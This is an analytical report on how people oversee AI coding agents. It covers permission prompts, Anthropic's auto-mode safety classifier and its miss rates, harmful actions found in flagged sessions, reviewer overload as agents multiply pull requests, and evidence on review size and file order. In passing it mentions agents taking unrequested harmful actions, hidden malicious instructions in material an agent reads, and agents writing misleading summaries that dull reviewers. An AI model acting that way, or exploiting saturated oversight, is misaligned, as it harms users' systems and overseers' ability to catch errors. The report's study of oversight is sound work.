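Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, and they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They tested the version available in April 2026. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model by default and given it more information, including whether a deletion would destroy unsaved changes. The result from Ji and colleagues may no longer hold, but it shows how much a miss rate depends on the choice of test cases. The commands in the tester study were "clearly dangerous", and both classifiers and people presumably do best on such commands, which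 makes the testers' 13.6% look worse.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a command's effects can depend on files that its text does not reveal. A reviewer who sees only the command therefore cannot catch some errors.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

People reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as evidence that they scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, because a plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes the whole job in ordinary language.

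But users may reject a plan only because they want to change it. They can approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it and check each edit by hand, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The last option counts as a rejection, even if the user likes almost all of the plan and just wants a different file name. Refusing a command is more disruptive, because the agent stops working unless the user adds a comment.

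Suppose ten of every 100 plans contain a serious error, and users reject 39 of the 100. They might catch eight of the ten and send back 31 others over matters of taste, or they might catch two and send back 37 others. The rejection rate is the same, but the miss rate is 20% in the first case and 80% in the second. To find out which is closer, Anthropic would have to put known errors into plans, as it did with commands. The fact that people reject plans more often than commands does not by itself show that approving one plan is a safer check than approving 40 commands.

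### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for damage in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. It found harmful actions at production level or worse that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

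These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. For example, suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because these sessions are longer and contain more unusual activity, the share would be 2.4%. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions it started from in each mode and how many it flagged.

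The users weren't comparable either. Auto mode began as an optional preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and became the default only in August, so people using it in May and June did so because they or their employers had chosen it. The technology news site The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study of usage, notes that experienced users give the agent more freedom. These users may write clearer requests, which would make auto mode look better, but they may also take on riskier work, which would make it look worse.

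Saved rules also complicate the comparison. In a manual session, a command that matches a broad allow rule runs without a prompt, whereas auto mode ignores such rules and sends the command to the classifier. Some of the harm under "manual approval" may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. The comparison can still help an organisation choose between the two modes as its staff actually use them, but it is weak evidence of how well people judge the prompts they see.

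### Changing the reviewer's job

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by automating most of the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues argue for redesigning the system around the person instead. Their main claim is that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more an automatic system does, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, so tired reviewers end up rewarding agents for plans that are easy to skim.

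Several of their proposals concern which decisions reach a person, and in what form. Developers would specify in advance what an agent may do without approval. The agent would finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so the reviewer could judge related actions side by side. Software would check anything that doesn't require judgment. The agent would have to stop for explicit verification before a consequential step, and it might offer several alternatives instead of a single action to accept or refuse. The screen might also prompt the reviewer to state what assumption the approval rests on, or to write down their own view before seeing the agent's.

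Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that employers enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, use shifts for long jobs and have reviewers practise regularly without AI. They want reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work, and they want employers to drop output targets that punish careful reading. Organisations could also watch for signs of failing attention, such as review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. They could plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

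Auto mode already does some of this by asking the user to make fewer decisions. The disagreement is about the later effect on users, who get little practice in judging the work if they see almost nothing until it is finished.

The tester study can't settle this disagreement because it tested only one way of involving people, a yes-or-no prompt in the middle of other work. People might do much better with a batch of related changes, or with a rare prompt that looked different from the rest. But Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested that either. Their position paper draws mostly on research about other kinds of automation and on early studies of AI use. The 17% figure suggests that breaks and rotation would achieve little alone, because even testers early in a session missed most of the dangerous commands. Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary makes sense in a large company, but a programmer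 working alone can't do it. Planted errors have the best support, because Anthropic's experiment in effect planted one error per person and exposed a failure that approval rates could not.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Judging by Anthropic's figures on saved rules, users already seem to be adapting, but largely by saving rules that stop the prompts from appearing.

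Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and fuller records would solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and can themselves cause anchoring. They also admit that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder. This may be the biggest practical obstacle, since many people have already chosen to skip the prompts.

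### The remaining 11%

Willison accepts the case against constant prompts, writing that "Confirmation fatigue is real", and agrees that auto mode is better. But he objects that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries less about accidents than about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims to have dealt with them.

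Auto mode's 11% miss rate is far lower than the testers', so it would let more dangerous commands through than they did only if it led agents to attempt nearly eight times as many. Longer unsupervised runs will probably increase the number of attempts somewhat, but an eightfold rise seems unlikely in the near term. However, auto mode is already worse than a careful person who misses one in 20. Anthropic's engineers concede this, writing that for users who check every action carefully the change is "arguably a regression".

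Willison's own answer is to deny agents access to data or tools that could do serious harm. This approach doesn't depend on a human or machine making the right decision at the right moment, but it rules out some of the work people want agents to do, such as repairing a live system.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though people in a study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The recommendation is consistent with that result if people pay more attention to a few important requests than to the fiftieth routine one. Graded escalation, the practice of giving items more or less review according to their estimated risk, relies on this assumption. The assumption is reasonable, but the study did not test it, because its dangerous commands appeared without warning among ordinary ones.

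Users can create such a checkpoint with a rule that always triggers a prompt, even in auto mode. These rules match a command's wording, not its consequences, so users have to predict which commands will matter. A rule covering every push to a shared repository will mostly flag harmless pushes, and if there are enough of them, the user will again be approving a long run of safe requests.

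## A software company that doubled its output: what happened to code review

Reviewers who check finished pull requests make one large decision instead of many small ones, but they still get busier if agents help everyone finish more pull requests. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this at a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity as the number of pull requests merged into the main code per engineer per month. It set no spending limit on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most firms would see.

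The company gave the researchers its pull-request history and its logs of who used the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

### How much of the rise came from AI

Early adopters of AI already produced far more than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.3 and theirs by 1.1, so the method credits AI with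 1.3/1.1, a gain of about 18%. A regression makes this comparison for everyone at once:

log(*y*<sub>it</sub>) = *α*<sub>i</sub> + *γ*<sub>t</sub> + *β* × Adopted<sub>it</sub> + *ε*<sub>it</sub>

Here *y* is the number of pull requests that developer *i* opened in month *t*, *α* is that developer's usual level, and *γ* is the effect of anything that influenced all developers that month. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, *β* is the effect of using AI, and *ε* is what remains unexplained.

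A fuller version also counts how much code each developer has already written with AI. In this version, output rises by about 12% when a developer starts using AI and grows with use to about 1.46 times its original level by April 2026. These estimates are causal only if adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same path as their colleagues'. Adopters' output was flat relative to their colleagues' before they adopted, which supports the assumption, but nobody assigned the tools at random. Productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster, which could inflate the part of the gain that grows with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, compared with 22% for the equation above, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. AI very probably raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

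The method doesn't work for code review because automated review reached the whole company at about the same time, leaving no comparable group without it. He and colleagues therefore report the review figures as simple trends, and other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

### Where the extra reviewing went

The number of pull requests at the company rose by a factor of 3.1, because output per developer roughly doubled and the number of active developers rose by about half. The number of reviewers also rose by about half, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many pull requests to review. At any firm where the people who write code also review it, doubling what each person writes should double what each has to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the amount of material per reviewer more than doubled.

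The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without commenting stayed at around half. Over the same period, the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The total amount of human review increased because volume grew so much, but these percentages don't show the increase. The table applies them to every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

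| | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| Silent human approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9× |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9× |

Reviews with comments grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed feedback. Most of the extra pull requests got a silent approval or no human review.

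A reviewer who silently approves a change may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. Like the approval rate for permission prompts, the share of silent approvals doesn't measure how many errors people missed.

Automated review partly replaced human review rather than only adding to it. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from about 89% to 68%. By the end, 32% had no human review and 16% had no automated review, so between 16% and 32% had been checked only by a machine. Some of this was company policy, since late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

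This also made the review process look faster than it was. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours to go from first commit (saved change) to merge, and that threshold then fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company had cleared its backlog by giving fewer changes a detailed human review.

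Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. This fits the explanation that reviewers were overloaded in general better than the explanation that they especially trusted AI, although by the end about 90% of pull requests were AI-written, leaving few others for comparison.

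### Flat rates of reverts and follow-up fixes

The available measures show no increase in how often engineers had to undo or repair changes. An increase would be expected if the thinner review had let many more bad changes through. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and they did not become a larger share of a developer's work after that developer adopted AI.

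He and colleagues also checked how often the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository (code collection) within seven days. A bug fix was 5.3 percentage points more likely after an AI-written pull request than after others, against a base rate of 45.5%. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests these authors were simply busier. After allowing for that, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. A 14-day window gave a similar result.

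These findings deserve as much weight as the fall in human review. If many more changes had been bad enough to undo within days, the revert rate would probably have risen. The automated reviewers may have caught the problems that people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may not have been finding many problems.

But both measures can miss problems. Engineers revert a change only if they notice something wrong, and with a coding agent they may find it easier to write a fix than to revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, by an estimated 2.6 times compared with 1.8 times. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes addressed old bugs or new ones.

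The follow-up test is also limited because it compares AI-written pull requests with others from the same month, and human review became thinner for both. If thinner review let more bugs through equally in both groups, the test would still show no difference. It also leaves out repairs that someone else made or that came more than two weeks later. Neither measure directly counts undiscovered defects or outages, or shows whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

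### What reviewers elsewhere report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, November 2026) found similar strain at a much larger firm. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there, and got 2,590 usable responses. They asked how often reviewers met particular problems, and whether this had changed since their colleagues began writing code with AI.

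Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. About a third (35%) said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. This happened more often than before for 47% and less often for 19%. Reviewing had also become more mentally draining for 56%. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

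The survey gives less support to the idea that changes increasingly skip human review. Only 15% said that, at least half the time, colleagues merged a pull request without a review the respondent had wanted to give, and there was no clear change since AI arrived. 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger matters such as design and intent. If machines now point out the small mistakes, this shift could explain some of the missing comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

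People who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because heavy loads had led them to try it. Still, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. These answers rely on people's own judgment and memory, and only about 9% of those invited took part. Overloaded reviewers may have been more eager to respond, or too busy to respond.

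For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, an October survey, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) recruited people through open-source projects and LinkedIn rather than from a single employer. They analyzed responses from 239 people in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. 77.8% said the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

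The survey also asked whether respondents would accept eight kinds of code change without further explanation if the automatic tests had passed. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written version and 19.7% an AI-written one. Respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version for every kind of change. The difference may be exaggerated, because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned explanations from a human.

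Many also said they required AI-written work to meet extra conditions before they reviewed it. Two thirds (66.5%) wanted the tests to pass first, and 56.9% wanted a clear description. This sounds stricter than the silent approvals at the company, but people may treat a hypothetical change more carefully than one of many real changes they review in a day. Open-source maintainers, who look after a project's code, can also refuse a stranger's work more easily than employees can refuse a colleague's.

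Together, the surveys make it likely that the rising volume of code and the strain on reviewers extend well beyond one company. They don't show that reviewers elsewhere are missing more errors, or that machines are replacing them to the same extent.

### Conflicting evidence from open source

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used public records to follow 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI agents' open-source pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last. Approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. But the agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals would be justified.

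Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review of agents' work became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the person who had set the agent to work. Independent review looks more common for agents than for people if that person counts as a reviewer, and less common if they count as the author.

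Automated review doesn't necessarily reduce people's workload either. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer and 1,902 who didn't. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Human contributors submitted more at first and then less, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Maintainers may have adopted the tool because they expected more work, so it may not have caused all of the increase, but there is little sign that it freed up their time.

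### Oversight saturation

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can review. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they expect fatigue, automation bias and a gradual loss of skill to weaken scrutiny. The weakening can go unnoticed for a long time before an error causes visible harm.

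The basic constraint is arithmetic:

time per reviewed change = (reviewers × hours each) / (changes × share reviewed).

Suppose ten people each spend eight hours a week on review and get through 160 pull requests, at half an hour each. At the company's growth rates, fifteen people would have 120 hours for 496 pull requests, or about 14.5 minutes each. If the share receiving human review also fell from 89% to 68%, they would have 379 to review and about 19 minutes for each. They would still have much less time per review than before, even after dropping nearly a quarter of the reviews, and the changes are longer. The only alternatives are more hours, more reviewers, faster ways of reading, or a growing queue.

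AI developers report signs of the same problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as its models write it. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI. Development of any work those people couldn't explain would stop until they could. Auditing a sample takes far less time than reading everything, but it leaves most changes unchecked.

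*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once volume stays above reviewers' capacity, and that the remedy is to limit how much enters review. Choosing what to admit is difficult, because an AI filter can make the errors that review is meant to catch, while a human filter uses up reviewers' time. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. Above that limit, an organisation would slow the work down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Low-risk, reversible actions could go through automatic checks instead. A company that has promised to double its merged pull requests has a reason not to slow anything down, so it would probably need to set the limit before setting the target.

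Authors can also do more of the checking before they ask for a review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, respondents picked this as one of their two most helpful measures more often than any other change to how their teams worked. This is their opinion, not a measured effect, but checking first would at least shift some of the work to the person whose output is growing.

Besides planted errors, Reid and colleagues suggest another test of whether reviewers are saturated. A company can have people judge past cases with ample time, then compare the results with what reviewers catch under their usual load. This would show how many errors reviewers miss because of the load, which revert rates and counts of silent approvals can't show.

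## Code changes of different sizes: how much a reviewer can check at once

A team can limit the size of each change as well as the number of changes a reviewer gets. The usual advice is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. This advice comes from a study that SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, completed in 2006 at the networking company Cisco. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a Cisco conferencing product before it entered the shared code.

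*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's own summary on AgileConnection, reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. The average is 1,280 lines per review, over three times the recommended maximum. Either a few very large reviews raised the average or Cisco's developers often exceeded the limit.

Once a change exceeded about 200 lines, reviewers reported far fewer defects per thousand lines. SmartBear also advises reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The time limit partly follows from the limits on size and speed, since reading 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. SmartBear also says that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes. That is plausible, but reviews longer than an hour probably differ from shorter ones in other ways too.

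SmartBear was selling the product that Cisco's developers used throughout the study, and has since cited the results to promote it. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post that works through the original report, SmartBear also credited the product with finding defects seven times as fast as traditional inspections. Nobody at Cisco reviewed code the traditional way for comparison. The measure SmartBear used is a bigger problem than its commercial motive.

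### Defects per thousand lines

SmartBear treated the number of defects found per thousand lines as a sign of how well people reviewed. This works when two people review the same code. When they review different changes, the result also depends on how many defects were there to find:

defects found per 1,000 lines = actual defects per 1,000 lines × share found.

Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco changes contained. The figures below are invented to show why that matters.

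| Change | Lines | Actual defects | Defects found | Found per 1,000 lines | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small new feature | 100 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 80% |
| Large change, mostly renaming | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 80% |
| Large new feature | 1,000 | 50 | 8 | 8 | 16% |

The density of defects found is four fifths lower in the second and third rows than in the first, but the reviewer does just as well in the second row and misses most of the defects in the third. We can't tell these two cases apart using Cisco's data. Large changes could easily have fewer defects per line, because many of them move files, rename things or add generated code.

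Small changes can also have a very high defect density simply because they have few lines. A single defect works out to 100 per thousand lines in a 10-line change, but only 1 per thousand in a 1,000-line change. SmartBear didn't trust the defect records in its own tool, so it counted defects by reading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews, and found none in 61% of them. It defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, which could include style changes.

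The findings on speed and size are hard to reconcile. A review's defect density equals the defects found per hour divided by the lines read per hour. The original report found no clear link between reading speed and the size of the change, and described defects found per hour as constant. If both were strictly true, density could not fall as changes got larger. The observed fall probably comes from a few small reviews with unusually high hourly counts, which the report also mentions. This makes it less likely that reviewers become much worse at around 200 lines.

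The evidence for reading slowly is somewhat stronger. In 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. Reviewers who skim will surely miss some defects, but people also read easy code faster, and easy code has fewer defects. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign reading speeds at random, using code with known defects.

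Computer Weekly's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, which advertises a later SmartBear white paper, gives a "yield" of 70% to 90% for reviews within the recommended limits. If yield means the share of defects found, it can't be determined from defect density, and two experiments with planted defects suggest a lower number.

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), 28 professional developers and students reviewed a change of about 100 lines with three defects. They read roughly 430 lines an hour and found 37 of a possible 84 defects, or 44%. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 people reviewed five files of 44 to 63 lines each, with two defects, and found 48% of the defects. Both changes were well within the recommended size, yet reviewers missed about half the defects. The planted defects may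 have been harder to find than usual, and the reviewers didn't know the code well.

Neither experiment compared small changes with large ones, so they don't show that size is unimportant. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which people reviewed small changes more effectively than long, complex ones. Smaller changes are probably better on the whole, but there is no good evidence of a sharp boundary at 200 or 400 lines.

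### Too little context

A much larger study suggests that very small changes may have problems too. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 merged pull requests, each changing at least two files, from 182 GitHub projects. To estimate what reviewers had missed, they looked at the next pull request that changed the same file. If the file was part of a commit whose message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", they counted it as having had a latent bug at the earlier review.

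By this measure, more than 60% of files had a latent bug in pull requests that changed two or three files, compared with 35.1% in those that changed ten and over 59% in those that changed more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not show a reviewer enough of the surrounding code, while a very large one spreads attention too thinly. They warn against treating ten files as an ideal size.

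Small changes look the best reviewed in the Cisco results and among the worst reviewed in these. But SmartBear counted the defects that reviewers caught per line, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted apparent misses per file. Even if both counts are accurate, they may show little about the share of defects that reviewers find.

The measure of latent bugs is also very noisy. It classified 57.5% of all the files as buggy, which seems far too high. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) provide a rough check in *Who Finishes the Job?*. They tracked 4,505 merged pull requests by AI agents for 30 days and found that 1,032 were followed by a fix that touched one of the same files. Human annotators and a language model examined these fixes and found that only 203 of the pull requests had a fix that corrected the original change. If the GitHub projects are similar, most of the "latent bugs" were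 not bugs in the original change.

The figure for small pull requests may also be high because developers often make small changes to files that already have problems, and those files are likely to need another fix soon, however well someone reviews them. Rahman and colleagues did not adjust for how complex a file was or how often it changed, and they did not measure how much context reviewers saw. Their results are therefore weak evidence that small changes hide problems. Examples of changes that make sense only together, such as the one below, are more convincing.

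They also found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by 8.7%, so ten additional files would lower them by about 60%. The odds would fall like this if reviewers wrote roughly the same number of comments however much they had to read, as the median reviewer seemed to do at the company that doubled its output.

### The first file and the last

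GitHub and other review tools usually list changed files in alphabetical order, so a file's name can affect how carefully people read it. In an experiment, Fregnan and colleagues gave participants five files with two defects, one in the first file and one in the last, and swapped the defects' positions for about half of the participants.

One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. When it was in the first file, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. The other defect was a missing instruction that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost. For this one, the detection rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both defects, though, 34 people found only the one in the first file and 16 found only the one in the last, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The first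 file was on people's screens for 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.1 for the last. Yet about three quarters of the participants thought that position had made no difference to them.

Rahman and colleagues found only a tiny effect of file position in their GitHub data. The share of files with a latent bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. Position may not explain even this increase, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, and large pull requests differ from small ones in other ways. Reviewers can also ignore the order on the screen. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 57.6% of developers said they used some other order.

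The experiment is better evidence because it assigned the order at random, and it suggests an easy improvement. Authors can put the riskiest file first or tell reviewers where to start. A team with two reviewers could have them start at opposite ends. Otherwise both may tire before they reach the same files, so the second review would be weakest where the first was. No one seems to have tested this on real teams.

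### Tangled changes

A tangled change mixes work with different purposes, such as fixing a bug and reorganising unrelated code. The reviewer has to work out which lines are meant to change what the program does. Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, examined 453 changes to open-source projects by hand and found that up to 29% mixed several issues.

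In a user study with students, Tao and Kim found that people answered questions about a tangled change more accurately, in a similar amount of time, when they saw it as separate groups of related edits. Di Biase and colleagues tested this finding in an experiment with 28 participants. Half received a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code in one pull request, and the other half received them in two. The first group found 20 defects in total and the second found 17, which is not a meaningful difference. The groups also took about the same time and understood the purpose of the change about equally well.

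The group with the split version did raise fewer false alarms, one compared with six, but with so few cases and several outcomes tested, that difference could be due to chance. The same group also made more suggestions for improvement, 19 compared with seven, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A reviewer can understand what a change does without noticing what is wrong with it, and 100 lines may be too few for tangling to cause much confusion. Fourteen people per group is also too few to rule out a moderate benefit. So there is fair evidence that separating unrelated work makes a change easier to understand, but not yet that it helps reviewers catch more defects.

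Splitting a change can also cause problems. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that can store its data in one of several ways. One edit replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list of available options, and another makes "sqlite" the default. Applying either edit without the other breaks the program, because the default is then missing from the list. A reviewer who saw only the change to the default couldn't tell whether it was safe.

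Jiang and colleagues tested methods for automatically splitting a patch into a series of smaller steps, using 131 patches written by an AI agent. With four existing methods, 20.6% to 37.4% of the series had at least one step after which the code would not run. With their own method, RucTangle, the code ran after every step in every series. RucTangle runs a check after each step, tries a different order or grouping if the check fails, and rejoins the pieces if nothing else works.

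### Splitting a 1,200-line change

Suppose an agent adds refunds to an online shop and submits 1,200 changed lines. Of these, 640 rename "customer" to "account", 380 add the refunds, and 180 change how long users stay logged in. The refund code has a serious error. One function pays out whatever amount it receives, and is written on the assumption that other code has checked that amount against the original payment, but the web page that calls the function doesn't check it.

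A team that follows the 200-line advice literally could split the change alphabetically into six 200-line pieces. The function might be in the second piece and the web page in the fifth. Each looks reasonable alone, particularly if different people review them or a day passes between reviews. Some pieces also won't run, because one renames a function that another still calls by its old name. The reviewer therefore can't rely on tests of each piece.

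If the team splits the change by purpose instead, it gets three parts of 640, 380 and 180 lines. The largest is longer than any version of the advice allows, but the reviewer only has to check whether anything changed besides the name, and software can do much of that. Both halves of the refund error are now in the same 380 lines, so the reviewer has what is needed to find it, but may still miss it. Cutting the refund part in two to get under 200 lines could separate the halves of the error again.

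Splitting by purpose also helps the reviewer decide where to spend time. A reviewer who has two hours for the whole change and reads all six arbitrary pieces at the same pace covers 600 lines an hour. A reviewer who knows which part is the renaming might get through it in 24 minutes, leaving 96 minutes to read the other 560 lines, which contain the risky code, at 350 lines an hour.

If the 640 lines of renaming are correct, even a perfect reviewer would find no defects in them, and by SmartBear's measure that would look like a failed review of an oversized change.

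### Line limits for AI-written code

The evidence on whether agents write larger changes than people is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that agents' patches are twice as large as human ones on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems used to test agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research on GitHub that found agents' pull requests were smaller than people's. At the company that doubled its output, the median pull request afterward had only 61 changed lines. A 200-line limit would not have affected most pull requests there or reduced the number waiting for review.

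Projects are less likely to accept large changes from agents than small ones. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports this after adjusting for which agent wrote the change and how much reviewers engaged with it, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis that found the same pattern for every agent it covered. This may be because large changes contain more problems or because reviewers give up on them. Neither explanation shows how many errors reviewers miss in the large changes they accept.

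The number of commits in a pull request may be a better warning sign than the number of lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' pull requests within the same project, holding the number of changed files fixed. A pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days. Many commits often mean that the agent or a person had to keep correcting the work, so a short change with many commits may deserve a closer look than a long one with few.

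None of these studies measured what share of errors people find in AI-written changes of different sizes, so there is no basis for applying the Cisco threshold to them or setting a different one. Zhong, Noei and colleagues treat anything over 500 changed lines as a warning sign in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), but they adapted that rule from earlier work and did not test it against missed defects. A size limit is still useful as a prompt to ask whether a change contains more than one job, but it should allow exceptions for long mechanical changes and for edits that belong together.

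Agents make this kind of splitting easier because they can do the tedious work of reorganising a finished change. Jiang and colleagues found that RucTangle's series of smaller changes gave some benefit to two agents that later repaired errors in the code. The share of errors fixed on the first try rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one agent and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. Some of this gain may have come from the extra information the agents received about which step had probably caused the error. Whether human reviewers would benefit is still untested.

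Agents can also write notes to guide the reviewer through each part, but these may mislead. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added such notes, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. SmartBear concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, but the notes may instead have made reviewers less critical. SmartBear read a sample of these reviews and found reviewers disputing the notes, which shows that they were paying attention but not how much they missed. If an agent writes a fluent summary without rechecking its work, the summary could make reviewers less critical without the agent having caught any mistakes. In one of the repair attempts that Jiang and colleagues studied, a misleading note led an agent to keep doubting a correct fix.

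## When to stop an agent for a check: task length and reversibility

A pull request reaches its reviewer after the agent has finished. During a long task, the user can also stop the agent after every step or at a few chosen points. Checking every step catches an error before the agent builds on it, but it can take as long as doing the job by hand. If the user checks only at the end and finds that step 2 of 12 went wrong, the agent may have to redo almost everything.

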